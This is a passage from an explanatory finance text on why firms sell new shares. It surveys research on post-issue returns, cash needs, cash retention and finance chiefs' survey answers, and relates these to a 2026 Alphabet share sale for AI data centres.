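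Alphabet and Meta both had a high market value relative to their assets (a high q), so on this evidence their share prices should hardly have moved. A fall of 4% is larger than the theory predicts, unless investors doubted that AI data centres were as good an opportunity as Google's search engine had been. The ratio q can't be used to separate the two opportunities, because it measures the company as a whole. Overpriced shares also push up q as much as good projects do, so a firm that is timing the market can look like a firm with excellent prospects. Low returns in later years would indicate that the shares had been overpriced.

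Fu and Smith (2022) report in *Strategic financial management Part II* that industrial firms had poor returns after selling shares, while regulated utilities did not. Utilities sell shares fairly routinely to pay for power stations and grids, and a regulator limits both what they build and what they earn on it, so their managers have less room to waste money or exploit a high share price. AI data centres look a lot like power stations as investments, but no regulator approves the spending or guarantees the return.

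### Returns in later years

In 1995 Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter reported that shares in firms that sold stock had returned 72% on average in the year before the sale and less than normal over the next five years. Ritter later extended the work to 7,760 sales between 1970 and 2000. To estimate normal returns, he paired each seller, where possible, with a firm of about the same size and a similar ratio of market value to book value that hadn't sold shares for at least five years. He found matches for 6,638 of the sales.

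| Period after the sale | Sellers' return | Similar firms' return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 7.4% | 5.4% | +2.0 |
| Next six months | 2.2% | 5.6% | −3.4 |
| Second year | 5.3% | 13.6% | −8.3 |
| Third year | 12.3% | 15.6% | −3.3 |
| Fourth year | 14.2% | 16.9% | −2.7 |
| Fifth year | 14.2% | 15.9% | −1.7 |

Over the five years, the sellers returned 11.3% a year and the similar firms 14.7%. At those rates, $100 invested in each group would have grown to about $171 for the sellers and $199 for the others.

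The sellers did slightly better than the others in the first six months. Ritter suspects this is because shares that have recently risen keep rising for a while, and because managers take care not to disappoint investors just after selling them shares, for fear of lawsuits. Most of the sellers' underperformance came in the following 18 months. By December 2026, barely six months had passed since Alphabet's share sale, so its share price up to then does not show whether it sold at a good time.

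Spiess and Affleck-Graves, who also published in 1995, looked only at sales in which all the money went to the company and none to existing shareholders. They found an even bigger gap, with the 1,247 sellers in their sample returning 56% over five years and similar firms returning 98%.

Low returns after a sale are the best evidence that firms successfully time the market. DeAngelo et al. (2010) quote Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler, the best-known advocates of market timing, as relying on these low returns to show that firms sell overpriced shares. The other facts Baker and Wurgler cite, such as firms selling after prices have risen, also fit theories in which shares are always correctly priced. This is why researchers have long argued over whether the returns are low.

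### The dispute over benchmarks

No one can observe what the sellers' shares would have returned if investors had priced them correctly, so every study has to choose a comparison. Matching sellers to other firms by size alone is a poor choice, because firms that sell shares tend to be growth firms, whose shares are expensive relative to book value. Over much of the period, such shares returned less than cheap ones whether or not the firm sold stock, and Ritter's pairs allow for this.

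Other studies use a statistical model instead, most commonly one that predicts a portfolio's monthly return from three things: the return on the whole market, the gap in returns between small and large firms, and the gap between cheap and expensive shares. The abnormal return is the part the model can't account for. The table gives yearly abnormal returns from four studies. The middle column weights every firm equally, and the last column gives large firms more weight.

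| Study | Equal weights | Large firms weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran and Ritter | −5.6% | −3.8% |
| Jegadeesh | −5.4% | −4.0% |
| Brav, Geczy and Gompers | −4.4% | −1.7% |
| Mitchell and Stafford | −4.0% | −0.4% |

(Jegadeesh's last figure comes from a portfolio of large firms only.)

All four studies find a clear shortfall in returns when every firm counts equally. When large firms count for more, the shortfall nearly vanishes in Mitchell and Stafford's study, and in Brav, Geczy and Gompers' study it is small enough that it could be due to chance. Ritter attributes most of the disagreement to the years each study covers. Many of the firms that sold shares between 1970 and 1972 collapsed in the following bear market and missed the recovery, and some studies leave them out. Ritter is not a neutral judge, since his own study is one of the two that find a shortfall among large firms.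 But he is right that a result is fragile when it depends so heavily on a few years, and his own result has the same weakness.

A share sale might also lower the return investors require. Eckbo, Masulis and Norli argued that selling shares reduces a firm's debt, which makes its shares safer, and that a six-factor model can account for the low returns. As a rough estimate, if investors want 6% a year more from a firm's shares than they can earn on cash, and the firm increases its shares by 20% and keeps the money in the bank, a sixth of the firm is now cash and investors want only 5% more. That explains one point of a yearly gap of 3.4 points. If a firm worth $4.5 trillion does the same with $80 billion, the extra return falls only from 6% to 5.9%, which is too little to matter.

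Ritter replies that the sellers aren't safe firms. Their shares swung about one and a half times as much as the market. After correcting for statistical biases, Denis and Kadlec found no drop in this figure following the sales. One reason may be that firms spend the money on risky expansion, which cancels out the safety gained from having less debt.

Low returns after share sales can have explanations other than overpricing or risk. Lyandres and colleagues showed that heavy investment accounts for part of the shortfall. The model in *Financing Uncertain Growth* can also produce low returns after share sales, and smaller shortfalls after bond sales, even though no manager is exploiting a wrong price.

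Returns on the days when firms report their earnings help separate these explanations, since overpriced shares should fall when bad news arrives. Jegadeesh, and separately Denis and Sarin, found that sellers' shares fell significantly on these days, from the second quarter after the sale until at least three years later. So investors were repeatedly disappointed, and a lower required return can't fully explain the returns after the sale.

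But poor returns after a share sale don't prove that managers knew the shares were overpriced. Ritter thinks that managers, like investors, were too optimistic. Firms tend to sell shares after a good year, often when their whole industry is expanding, and then they all earn less than they expected. A manager who believes the hype will sell shares to build more, and his buyers will lose money without his meaning to exploit them. Other firms do seem to exploit buyers knowingly. Rangan, and Teoh, Welch and Wong, found the worst returns at firms that had used aggressive accounting to raise their reported profits before the sale.

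In the AI boom, managers could easily share investors' optimism. Low returns on Alphabet's shares over the next five years would show that buyers overpaid in 2026, but not that Alphabet's managers thought so at the time.

### Timing without foresight

An example shows how pseudo market timing, Paul Schultz's argument, can explain low average returns even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose shares in some industry beat the market by 20% in half of all years and trail it by 20% in the other half, and nobody can predict which. One firm sells shares at the start. Four more sell at the end of the first year if it was good, and none do if it was bad. A researcher then averages the returns in the year after each sale.

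| How the two years go | Chance | Number of sales | Average return in the year after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then good | 25% | 5 | +20% |
| Good, then bad | 25% | 5 | −12% |
| Bad, then either | 50% | 1 | −20% |

On average, the researcher will find a return of −8%, and her result will be negative three times out of four. Yet an investor who bet the same amount against the sellers each year would make nothing on average. The researcher gets a negative result because sales cluster after good years, and a cluster just before a fall pulls her average down a lot.

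This criticism applies most to studies that count every sale equally, as Ritter's table of yearly returns does. The three-factor studies mostly avoid it by giving each month the same weight, however many firms have recently sold shares. They still find shortfalls of 4% to 6% a year when they weight firms equally, so pseudo timing can't explain the whole shortfall.

Giving each month the same weight helps rule out luck, but it also understates any skill managers have at timing the market. Managers with that skill would do most of their selling in the few months when shares are most overpriced, and equal weights reduce the influence of those months. Ritter makes this criticism of the study by Eckbo, Masulis and Norli, in which the four recent sellers in November 1964 together counted as much as nearly a thousand did in some later months.

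### The market as a whole

Managers might be better at spotting an overpriced market than an overpriced firm. Baker and Wurgler tested this in 2000 by calculating what fraction of the money American firms raised each year from selling shares and bonds came from shares. When this fraction was high, the whole stock market tended to do badly the following year. The fraction was highest in 1929. From 1928 to 1997, it predicted returns more reliably than the two usual measures of whether the market is expensive, the dividend yield and market value relative to book value.

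The result held in both halves of the period, but 70 years provide only 70 yearly returns, and a few crashes have a large influence on them. Pseudo timing is a particular worry because firms sell more shares while prices rise and stop when prices fall. The result is also consistent with Pástor and Veronesi's theory, in which firms sell shares when investors are content with a low return.

If the pattern still holds, it would matter more to AI investors than anything about Alphabet itself, because a high fraction of share sales would be a bad sign for the market even if no company had tried to time it.

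### Firms that already had the cash

The typical seller in these studies may have needed money. Chen and colleagues looked separately at firms that didn't need it, which makes their paper the closest comparison for the AI companies' sales. They worked out how much cash was normal for a firm given its industry, size and valuation, and called a firm cash-rich if its surplus over that amount was in the top third of American firms that year. Cash-rich firms made 756 of the 1,699 sales in their full sample.

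Prices fell 2.6% for cash-rich firms and 3.1% for the others, a difference that could be chance, whereas adverse selection theory predicts the largest falls for cash-rich firms. Chen and colleagues got the same result with several other measures of cash. They also compared sales by 130 firms that had sold shares both while cash-rich and while not, and found no difference between the two kinds of sale.

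Shares in cash-rich sellers did worse than shares in other sellers only later, over one, two and three years. Market timing would produce this pattern if investors were slow to recognise it. The published version, *Cash-rich seasoned equity issuers* (Chen, Dutordoir and Strong, 2025), also tests other motives, including caution, waste, taxes on foreign cash and the value of future projects, and concludes that the evidence mostly supports timing.

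That conclusion may be too confident. Using a four-factor model, Chen and colleagues found no significant shortfall among sellers as a whole. They found one among cash-rich sellers only over the first 12 months, and they call that evidence weak. Pseudo timing could explain part of that shortfall, because they gave more weight to months with more share sales. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. By a simpler measure, the average seller in the same sample trailed by 49% over three years.

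Qiuyu Chen's master's thesis, *Cash shortage and post-SEO stock performance* (2016), found that the firms that did badly after selling shares were those about to run short of cash, which looks like the opposite result. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a firm can have plenty of cash before a sale and still be on course to spend it all within a year. Both studies found that the reaction on the day was unrelated to how much the firm needed the money, so investors don't seem to punish a firm for selling shares it didn't need to sell, at least not immediately.

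### From small firms to trillion-dollar ones

The cash-rich sellers in these studies were typically very different from Alphabet. The median one had $85 million of assets and lost about 36% of that amount a year. Chen and colleagues give the example of Agios Pharmaceuticals, which sold $250 million of shares in 2017 while it held $541 million in cash, 87% of its assets. A company like that will spend the cash on research and has no profits to replace it. Investors may have reacted little to these sales because they knew the cash wouldn't last.

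Statistical models can't reliably extend these results to the largest firms. Chen and colleagues estimate that the price fall is about half a percentage point smaller for each doubling of a firm's assets. The median seller had $144 million of assets, and a firm with $500 billion is nearly twelve doublings larger. Taken literally, the estimate implies that its shares would rise by more than 3% when it announces a sale.

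The older evidence on large firms is mixed. Mitchell and Stafford found that only small firms with cheap shares did badly after selling stock, while Jegadeesh found that large firms did badly too. His large firms were large by the standards of the 1970s and 1980s, and they sold far more stock relative to their size than Alphabet did. The median sale in Chen and colleagues' sample raised about a third of the value of the firm's total assets. Alphabet raised less than 2% of its market value, so its sale is weaker evidence that its managers thought the price was too high.

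Future returns won't settle the question for these companies either. Suppose Alphabet's shares will trail their benchmark by an average of 3.4% a year, the average gap in Ritter's study, and that other factors typically put their return 25% above or below the benchmark's in any one year. An outsider would need more than 200 years of returns to tell the shortfall from bad luck.

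## Company accounts: which firms sell shares and what they do with the money

A firm's accounts can show, at least roughly, whether it needed the money it raised by selling shares, which its share price can't. They record how much cash the firm held before the sale, what it spent afterwards and what remained. *Seasoned equity offerings, market timing, and the corporate lifecycle* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2010) uses accounts to study 4,291 share sales by American industrial firms between 1973 and 2001 and estimate how many of the sellers would have run out of cash without the proceeds.

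### The run-out-of-cash test

For the test, DeAngelo and colleagues took a firm's cash at the end of the first full financial year after the sale and subtracted the money it had raised, assuming that it would have done everything else the same. If the result was below zero, the firm could not have carried out its plans without the sale or some other source of money.

Without the money from their share sales, 62.6% of the sellers would have run out of cash by the end of the following year, and 81.1% would have had less cash than was normal for firms of their industry, size and valuation. The median seller raised $30.4 million and had $18.3 million in cash at the end of that year.

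Three versions of the laundry show how the test works and how it can mislead. Each sells $100 of shares and builds the second plant, which raises its capital expenditure in the first year to $220 from the usual $80. Each has operating cash flow of $120 in both years. The third laundry also spends $150 on a new head office in the second year because it has so much money in the bank.

| Laundry | Cash after two years | Without the share sale | Also without the extra capital expenditure |
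|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with $30, builds the plant | $70 | −$30 | $110 |
| Starts with $150, builds the plant | $190 | $90 | $230 |
| Starts with $150, builds the plant and the head office | $40 | −$60 | $230 |

The test correctly picks out the first laundry as short of money. It also picks out the third, whose managers would never have built the head office if they hadn't sold the shares.

To deal with this problem, DeAngelo and colleagues reran the test as if every firm had kept its capital expenditure at the level of the year before the sale, and found that 40.3% would still have run out of cash. But this version understates the need for outside money. It treats the first laundry as having plenty of cash, though the firm could not have paid for its plant without the sale. The share of sellers that needed outside money was probably between 40% and 63%.

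A firm that needs outside money does not necessarily need to sell shares, because it may be able to borrow. Over the same period, 60.4% of the sellers increased their debt, and some could presumably have borrowed more. The test is evidence against the idea that managers sell shares purely because the price is high, but it does not explain why a firm short of cash would choose shares over a loan.

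The sample contains few firms like Alphabet. The closest are those among the 500 companies that had paid the most in dividends over their history, which made 333 of the sales. The median one had been on the stock market for 42 years and raised money equal to 5.3% of its assets. Even in this group, 58.4% would have run out of cash without the sale, or 28.2% if they had also stopped paying dividends. The Altman Z-score, a formula that predicts bankruptcy from accounting ratios, put 62.7% of them in the range where failure is a real risk. About a third cut their debt by at least half the amount they raised.

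A minority of sellers clearly did not need the money. In 387 cases, or 9%, the firm could have skipped the sale, carried out all its plans and still held more cash than normal, by over 10% of its assets. DeAngelo and colleagues think these firms were probably taking advantage of a high share price. A later study, *Cash‐holding Benefits and Their Influence on Seasoned Equity Offering Decisions*, counted firms whose surplus cash was larger than the sale itself, and found 480 among 3,438 sellers (14%) between 1996 and 2018.

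### Most firms with expensive shares don't sell any

DeAngelo and colleagues looked at all listed industrial firms, because studies of sellers alone can't show how many other firms had the same opportunity and didn't sell. They estimated that a firm had, on average, a 3.4% chance of selling shares in a given year.

They then compared a very good moment to sell shares with a very bad one. At the good moment, the firm's market value relative to book value is three times the median, and its shares have beaten the market by 75% over the past year and will trail it by 75% over the next three. At the bad moment, the ratio is half the median and the two returns are reversed. The chance of a sale was 8.0% at the good moment and 2.9% at the bad one, so most firms did not sell even at the good moment.

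A firm's age made more difference:

| | Listed for 1 year | Listed for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad moment to sell | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Very good moment to sell | 13.1% | 3.8% |

DeAngelo and colleagues estimated that a new company at the worst time to sell shares was more likely to sell them than an old one at the best time. The order reversed when they added two more measures of mispricing, which lowered the new company's chance to 4.5% and raised the old company's to 5.0%. But in every version, the great majority of firms with expensive shares sold none.

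The method probably understates how much managers try to time the market. Nobody can observe what managers expect their shares to do, so the study uses the shares' actual returns over the next three years, which are mostly luck. If managers foresee only a small part of those returns, even a real habit of selling shares before the price falls will show up only weakly in the data.

One result does suggest that the old dividend payers timed their share sales. Their odds of selling were about twice as high when the shares later trailed the market by 75% as when they later beat it by 75%. For firms that had never paid a dividend, the odds were only a fifth higher.

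This evidence is thin, though, because there were few such sales, the returns are not adjusted for risk, and a troubled company may do badly after selling shares even if its managers did not expect it to. Among the same firms, a high market value relative to book value did not significantly change the chance of a sale.

DeAngelo and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few firms sell shares when their shares are expensive. Buyers would soon notice if a firm did this often, and 90.8% of the sales came from firms that made three or fewer in 29 years. Managers may also be poor judges of their own share price. AIG, Citigroup and Lehman Brothers all bought back shares at high prices shortly before the 2008 crisis left them desperate for capital.

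### Shares for long needs, debt for short ones

Huang and Ritter (2020), in *Corporate cash shortfalls and financing decisions*, applied a similar test to firms that borrowed as well as those that sold shares. They studied American firms from 1972 to 2013, including 13,152 cases of a firm raising a substantial sum from shares and 26,324 of a firm raising one from debt. They calculated how much cash each firm would have had at the end of the same year without either kind of funding.

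By then, 53.9% of the share sellers and 75.0% of the borrowers would have run out of cash. By the end of the following year, 72.5% and 83.2% would have. Among firms that raised no substantial sum, only 6.3% would have run out in the year itself.

Huang and Ritter addressed the head office problem by replacing the firm's actual cash flow with its cash flow from the year before, which the new money could hardly have influenced. This lowered the share of sellers that would have run out of cash to 44.4%. A statistical forecast of cash flow gave 36.3%, the most cautious estimate.

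An impending cash shortage also predicted share sales better than valuation did. A firm that would otherwise run out of cash that year had a 24.8% chance of selling shares, compared with 6.2% for other firms. A large rise in the firm's market value relative to its assets added only 1.9 percentage points. When Huang and Ritter used the previous year's cash flow instead, the effect of a shortage fell from 18.6 points to 7.5, but it was still larger than the effect of valuation.

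They explain the choice between shares and debt by how long the need for money will last. A laundry that needs $100 once can borrow it and repay the loan from a few years of free cash flow. A laundry that will need $100 every year for ten years would soon reach its borrowing limit, so it does better to sell shares early and save its debt capacity. Among firms about to run out of cash, 70.1% of the profitable ones borrowed and 18.3% sold shares. Among those losing money, whose needs tend to persist, 53.2% borrowed and 48.2% sold shares, with some doing both.

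AI data centres don't fit neatly into this pattern. Huang and Ritter associate long-lasting needs for cash with losses and research, and short-lived needs with profitable firms buying buildings and machines. Alphabet is one of these profitable firms, which in their data usually borrow. But they usually borrow because this kind of spending tends to come in bursts, and the AI companies were planning for theirs to rise year after year. For a profitable company with a long-lasting need for cash, the theory therefore points to selling shares, while the usual pattern points to debt.

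Huang and Ritter also count a sale only if it raises at least 5% of the firm's assets and 3% of its market value. That rule excludes nearly all the small sums that firms receive when employees exercise share options, but it would also exclude an $80 billion sale by a company worth $4.5 trillion, because the sale would raise less than 2% of the company's market value.

### How much of the money stays in the bank

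A firm that sells shares to fund planned spending should soon spend the money, while a firm that sells because its share price is high, or to build a reserve, should still hold it as cash. Kim and Weisbach (*Motivations for Public Equity Offers*, 2005) were among the first to measure this, using share sales in 38 countries between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that firms still held 62.1 cents of each dollar raised as cash after one year and 46.8 cents after four.

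The published version, Kim and Weisbach (2008), has a slightly larger sample of 13,142 sales and lower figures. Later papers quote these as 53 cents at the end of the year of the sale and 42 cents a year later.

McLean (2011), in *Share issuance and cash savings*, found that American firms had come to save much more of what they raised. They kept 23 cents of each dollar in the 1970s and 60 cents in the most recent decade of the study. The estimates use different methods, but most of them are large:

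| Study | Firms | Cents of each dollar kept as cash |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Weisbach, published version | 38 countries, 1990–2003 | 53 in the year of the sale, 42 a year later |
| McLean | American, 1970s | 23 |
| McLean | American, latest decade | 60 |
| Huang and Ritter | American, 1972–2013 | 63 in the year of the sale |
| DeAngelo and colleagues | American, 1973–2001 | 39 in the year of the sale, 22 a year later |

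DeAngelo and colleagues argue that even their 22 cents is not really saving, because a bigger firm needs more cash to run. Suppose the laundry has $1,000 of assets, $70 of it in cash, and sells $300 of shares. Two years later it has $1,900 of assets and $135 in cash. Its cash has risen by $65, or 22 cents for each dollar raised. But if it still kept 7% of its assets in cash, it would hold $133, so its growth explains all but $2 of the increase. With this adjustment, the median seller in their sample had kept just 0.6 of a cent per dollar raised one year after the sale.

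The adjustment makes sense for a growing manufacturer but much less for a firm that already had too much cash. Agios Pharmaceuticals held 87% of its assets in cash. If it had banked 87 cents of every dollar it raised, it would count as having saved nothing. So the 0.6 figure shows that ordinary sellers spend the money, but it is a poor measure for cash-rich firms.

Researchers disagree about why firms save the rest. McLean argues that they save as a precaution. Firms whose future income is uncertain save more, and they sell shares and save when selling is cheap so that they won't have to sell when it is expensive. According to the abstract of *Share issuance and cash savings*, market timing does not explain these effects. His sample includes every firm that received any money for new shares, even from employees exercising their options, so many of these firms did not set out to raise capital.

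Huang and Ritter think most firms that sell shares know they will need the money for future expenses. Because each sale has fixed costs, a firm that expects to lose money for three years sells enough shares to cover all three and keeps the cash in the bank until it needs it. They cite a study by David Denis and Stephen McKeon, who read the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen firms that needed outside money. In those reports, 76 of the firms said they expected to need more in later years.

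The two answers differ in whether the firm is insuring against a possible shortage or saving for one it expects. Its balance sheet at the end of the first year looks the same either way. Fixed costs are a weak reason for the largest companies to raise money early.

Firms that sell shares use the money in different ways. In *Liquidity management around seasoned equity offerings*, firms in industries that find it hard to raise funds stockpiled cash after the sale. Firms in other industries had high debt and little cash beforehand, and their long-term debt fell significantly afterwards. Kim and Weisbach found that firms with a high ratio of market value to assets kept more of each dollar as cash, while firms with a low ratio spent more on plant and on paying off debt.

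Kim and Weisbach interpret highly valued firms' large savings as a sign of market timing. Huang and Ritter's explanation fits too, because highly valued firms often have years of spending ahead of them. Kim and Weisbach also found that insiders' existing shares made up a larger part of the offering when valuations were high. The company's investment plans can't explain those sales, because the company receives none of the money. The insiders may have thought the price was too high, although someone whose wealth has just doubled might sell to spread the risk.

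Firms also save in good times across the economy as a whole. Andrea Eisfeldt and Tyler Muir (2016) studied American firms from 1980 onwards and found that they tend to raise a lot of outside money and add to their cash in the same years. Money kept in the bank earns little, so they infer that outside money must be cheap in those years or that firms place a high value on having it later. *Cash savings and capital markets* (McLean and Zhao, 2018) found that firms make large share sales when prices are high in order to build up a reserve, both in America and in other countries where outside funding is easy to get. In those countries, cautious firms hold no more cash than others once the money from share sales is excluded. Timing and insurance can therefore both explain the same share sale, since a firm that wants a reserve has good reason to build it while its shares are expensive.

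### Do firms borrow before they sell shares?

The pecking order theory predicts that when a firm spends more cash than it brings in, new debt will fill nearly all of the gap. In 1999 Lakshmi Shyam-Sunder and Stewart Myers tested this on 157 American firms with continuous records from 1971 to 1989, and found that about 75 cents of each dollar of the gap came from debt. This supported the theory well, but firms that stay listed for 19 years with complete records tend to be large and stable.

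Murray Frank and Vidhan Goyal repeated the test in 2003 on a much broader set of American firms from 1971 to 1998. In this sample, share sales followed the financing gap more closely than borrowing did. Large firms came closest to the pecking order, but even for them the pattern weakened in the 1990s. In 2005, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated that more than half of their sample firms violated the pecking order in a typical year between 1973 and 2002. Their count overstates how often firms sell shares to raise cash, because it includes shares given to employees or used to pay for acquisitions.

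All these tests work poorly for cash-rich firms. The gap that Frank and Goyal measure counts an increase in cash as a use of money. If the laundry has $150 in the bank, sells $100 of shares and deposits the proceeds, they would record a $100 gap filled with shares, just as if the laundry had been short of money. DeAngelo and colleagues designed their test partly to avoid this problem.

Company accounts contain plenty of evidence against a strict pecking order, in which firms sell shares only as a last resort. In one sample, the median seller that had never paid a dividend had debt equal to only 5.7% of its value, so it had hardly run out of lenders. *Strategic financial management* (2021) draws on about 7,000 American share sales between 1970 and 2017 and describes the sellers as mostly healthy firms with little debt and considerable room to borrow more.

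The same sales are hard to explain with the trade-off theory. If firms sold shares to get back to the right amount of debt, most sellers would have too much debt beforehand. Fu and Smith found that roughly 80% of the sales moved the firm away from its target leverage. These targets are estimates, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. A firm that sells shares to avoid debt therefore usually owes little already and wants to keep it that way, as one would expect if it were saving its debt capacity for later.

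### Traces of past share prices

In 2002, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler studied how past share sales affect a firm's debt. For each firm, they averaged past ratios of market value to book value, giving more weight to years in which the firm raised more outside money. A firm that raised $100 at a ratio of 1 and $300 at a ratio of 3 would have an average of 2.5. Firms with a high average had less debt, and the difference lasted for a decade or more. Baker and Wurgler concluded that firms sell shares when the price is high and don't later reverse the effect on their debt.

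Later researchers disputed both parts of that conclusion. Mark Leary and Michael Roberts found in 2005 that firms generally move back towards a target level of debt, but slowly, because raising money is costly. Share sales were a prominent exception, which does not fit the trade-off theory well. Aydoğan Alti found in 2006 that companies that first listed their shares when many others were doing so ended up with less debt than their target, but the difference had gone within two years. His evidence concerns newly listed companies, whose circumstances change quickly.

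Huang and Ritter object that firms with a high market value relative to book value tend to have large, long-lasting cash needs. Firms with a high average ratio may therefore simply be the ones that kept needing money.

### Sellers that already had the cash

Chen and colleagues found that 38.9% of sellers would have run out of cash by the end of the year in which they sold shares. The figure was 15.9% for cash-rich sellers and 57.2% for the others. About 26% of sellers had cash well above their normal level, compared with 15% of firms that did not sell.

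The cash-rich sellers put more of the proceeds into cash and working capital than other sellers did, and less into capital expenditure and research. In the two years after the sale, their profits worsened relative to those of similar firms that had not sold shares, while other sellers' profits kept pace. Statistical measures also suggested that the cash-rich sellers' shares were more overpriced at the time of sale than those of firms that sold none, which was not the case for other sellers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of market timing.

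Cash-rich sellers were less likely than others to be multinationals, which is evidence against a tax explanation. Until the end of 2017, American companies paid extra tax when they brought foreign profits home, so a firm with billions abroad might have sold shares at home instead.

The measures of overpricing are weak evidence because they compare a firm's market value with its book value and with what is usual in its industry. A drug company with one promising molecule has almost no book value and a large market value, so it will look overpriced whether or not investors are right about the molecule. If the molecule fails, the company's profits will disappoint as well. How firms use the money is better evidence, but many of the sellers were cash-rich only temporarily. Half of them would have had less cash than normal by the end of the year without the sale.

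### Why spending plans and share prices rise together

A company's accounts can look the same whether it sells shares to meet new demand or to profit from investors' excitement. Suppose a large hotel chain decides to outsource its washing, and a laundry company's shares rise from $10 to $12 on the news. The company then sells shares to pay for a new plant. The next year's accounts will show a high valuation, a share sale and heavy spending. They would show the same three things if investors had instead become too excited about laundries, and the managers had sold shares to profit from it and then built a plant to please them.

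Good news about a business raises its share price and the number of projects worth building at once, so accounts alone seldom show why a firm sold shares. DeAngelo and colleagues attributed the whole effect of a high valuation to market timing, an assumption that favours the timing explanation. When they allowed for how long a firm had been listed, that effect fell by about half, so some of it must have reflected young firms with a lot to build.

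Keeping the proceeds as cash doesn't show why a firm sold shares either. The firm could be timing the market, insuring itself or saving for a plant it will start next year. Researchers have tried two ways to tell these motives apart.

One approach is to build a model of a firm and fit it to the data, as Missaka Warusawitharana and Toni Whited did in 2016. In their model, a firm chooses how much to invest, how much cash to hold and when to sell or buy back shares, while its share price sometimes drifts away from its true value. They searched for the size of the drift that made their simulated firms behave most like real ones. They could then simulate how firms would act if shares were always correctly priced, which nobody can observe directly.

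They found that mispricing changes how firms fund themselves more than how much they invest. That fits Stein's advice that a patient manager should sell overpriced shares but invest only in worthwhile projects. By their estimates, responding to mispricing raises the value of existing shareholders' stakes by a few percent at most. The result depends on the model, because if firms sell shares for a reason it leaves out, the estimates may wrongly include those sales as responses to mispricing.

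The other way is to find share prices that moved for reasons unrelated to the business. Mozaffar Khan, Leonid Kogan and George Serafeim used mutual fund purchases to do this in a 2012 study. When savers put money into a fund, its managers often buy more of the shares they already own. Suppose a fund that holds shares in a laundry company receives a lot of new money, and its buying pushes the price from $10 to $10.50. The laundry has no more customers than before and no new reason to build a plant, so if it becomes more likely to sell shares, the price itself is probably the reason.

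In the year after funds with large inflows bought a firm's shares heavily, the firm was significantly more likely to sell new shares, and its insiders sold more of their own. This is probably the cleanest evidence that managers notice when their shares are expensive and act on it. But fund managers choose which shares to buy with the new money, so some of their purchases may reflect good news about the firm. The result also shows only that a high price makes a sale more likely. It doesn't show whether the firm needed the money, because a high price is a reason to sell either way. Even a very large fund's purchases move the share price of a company worth trillions of dollars much less than that of a small one.

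## Surveys: what finance chiefs say about selling shares

Since accounts seldom show why a firm sold shares, researchers have also asked the people who decide. For *The theory and practice of corporate finance*, Graham and Harvey (2001) sent a questionnaire in February 1999 to the finance chiefs of about 4,440 firms in the United States and Canada. Nearly 9% of them, 392, replied anonymously. About a quarter of their firms had sales below $100 million, and 42% had sales of at least $1 billion.

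Only the 38% of firms that had seriously considered selling shares answered the questions about it, so the results come from fewer than 150 people. They scored 13 possible reasons from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The table gives the main reasons and the percentage of finance chiefs who scored each at 3 or 4.

| What affects the decision to sell shares | Important or very important | Average score, large firms |
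|---|---|---|
| Dilution of earnings per share | 69% | 3.12 |
| How far the market undervalues or overvalues the shares | 67% | 2.71 |
| A recent rise in the share price | 63% | 2.47 |
| Shares for employee pay plans | 53% | 2.50 |
| Keeping to a target debt ratio | 52% | 2.58 |
| Shares are the least risky source of funds | 31% | 1.52 |
| Whether recent profits covered the firm's needs | 30% | 1.54 |
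| Shares give a better impression than debt | 21% | 1.00 |
| No other funds available | 16% | 0.84 |

Finance chiefs' answers offer little support for the signalling explanation. Only about a fifth thought it important that selling shares gives investors a better impression than borrowing, and those at large firms rated this reason 1 out of 4 on average. Even fewer, 10%, thought it important that borrowing gives the better impression.

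The valuation answer is ambiguous because a finance chief who refuses to sell undervalued shares and one eager to sell overvalued shares would both call valuation very important. Graham and Harvey interpret the answers mainly as reluctance to sell undervalued shares.

Insurance against a downturn was not among the 13 reasons, so its absence from the table says nothing about how much it matters.

### The worry about earnings per share

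The most common worry is that selling shares will lower earnings per share, which textbooks call a mistake. When the laundry sells ten shares at $10 to build a $100 plant, its earnings per share fall until the plant opens, but each share is still worth $10 if the plant is worth its cost. Because shareholders want a 10% return, the plant is worth $100 if it takes a year to build and then earns $11 a year forever.

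Earnings per share then fall from 60 cents to 54.5 cents in the first year and rise to 64.5 cents in the second. A shareholder who judged the sale by earnings per share would conclude, wrongly in both cases, that it first hurt her and then helped her.

By comparison, a $100 loan at 5% interest costs the laundry $3.95 a year after tax at a 21% rate. The last row of the table shows what happens if the laundry's shares trade at $20 instead of $10, so that it has to sell only five.

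| How the laundry pays for the plant | Earnings per share, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sells ten shares at $10 | 54.5 cents | 64.5 cents |
| Borrows $100 | 56.1 cents | 67.1 cents |
| Sells five shares at $20 | 57.1 cents | 67.6 cents |

Borrowing gives higher earnings per share when the share price is $10, and selling shares does when it is $20. With these interest and tax rates, selling shares becomes the better choice above roughly 25 times earnings. So a finance chief who cares only about earnings per share will tend to borrow when the price is low and sell shares when it is high. To an outsider this looks just like market timing, even though the finance chief has no opinion about what the shares are really worth.

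Graham and Harvey suggest in *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?* that managers may care about earnings per share, even though it can mislead them, because their bonuses depend on it or because they think investors price shares at a standard multiple of it. If investors always paid the laundry's original 16.7 times earnings, its shares would fall to $9.09 in the first year. Some of the managers' worry may also be about selling shares too cheaply, which does cost existing shareholders money.

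Two details suggest that part of the concern about earnings dilution is an error. Finance chiefs worried less about dilution when the chief executive had an MBA. Regulated utilities worried about it most, even though regulators generally let them earn the return their shareholders require. For a company selling less than 2% of itself, the dilution is tiny anyway.

### Almost everyone's shares are cheap

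A month after the main survey, with the Dow Jones index approaching a record 10,000, a separate poll asked finance executives about their own companies' shares. Graham and Harvey report that more than two-thirds called the shares undervalued and just 3% called them overvalued.

Graham (2022) reports in *Presidential Address* that 50% to 80% of finance chiefs at listed companies call their shares undervalued in a typical quarter, and that they did so during the internet bubble too. The figure was 83% in the second half of March 2020, as Covid spread.

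Many of these people must have been wrong, and Graham's other results suggest why. About half of the firms judge their share price against its past highs and lows, so a price that has fallen from its peak looks cheap whatever the business is worth. Managers also tend to leave the worst outcomes out of their forecasts. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $12, $11 or $7, for an average of $10. A manager who ignores the $7 case will think it is worth $11.50 and complain that the market is undervaluing it at $10.

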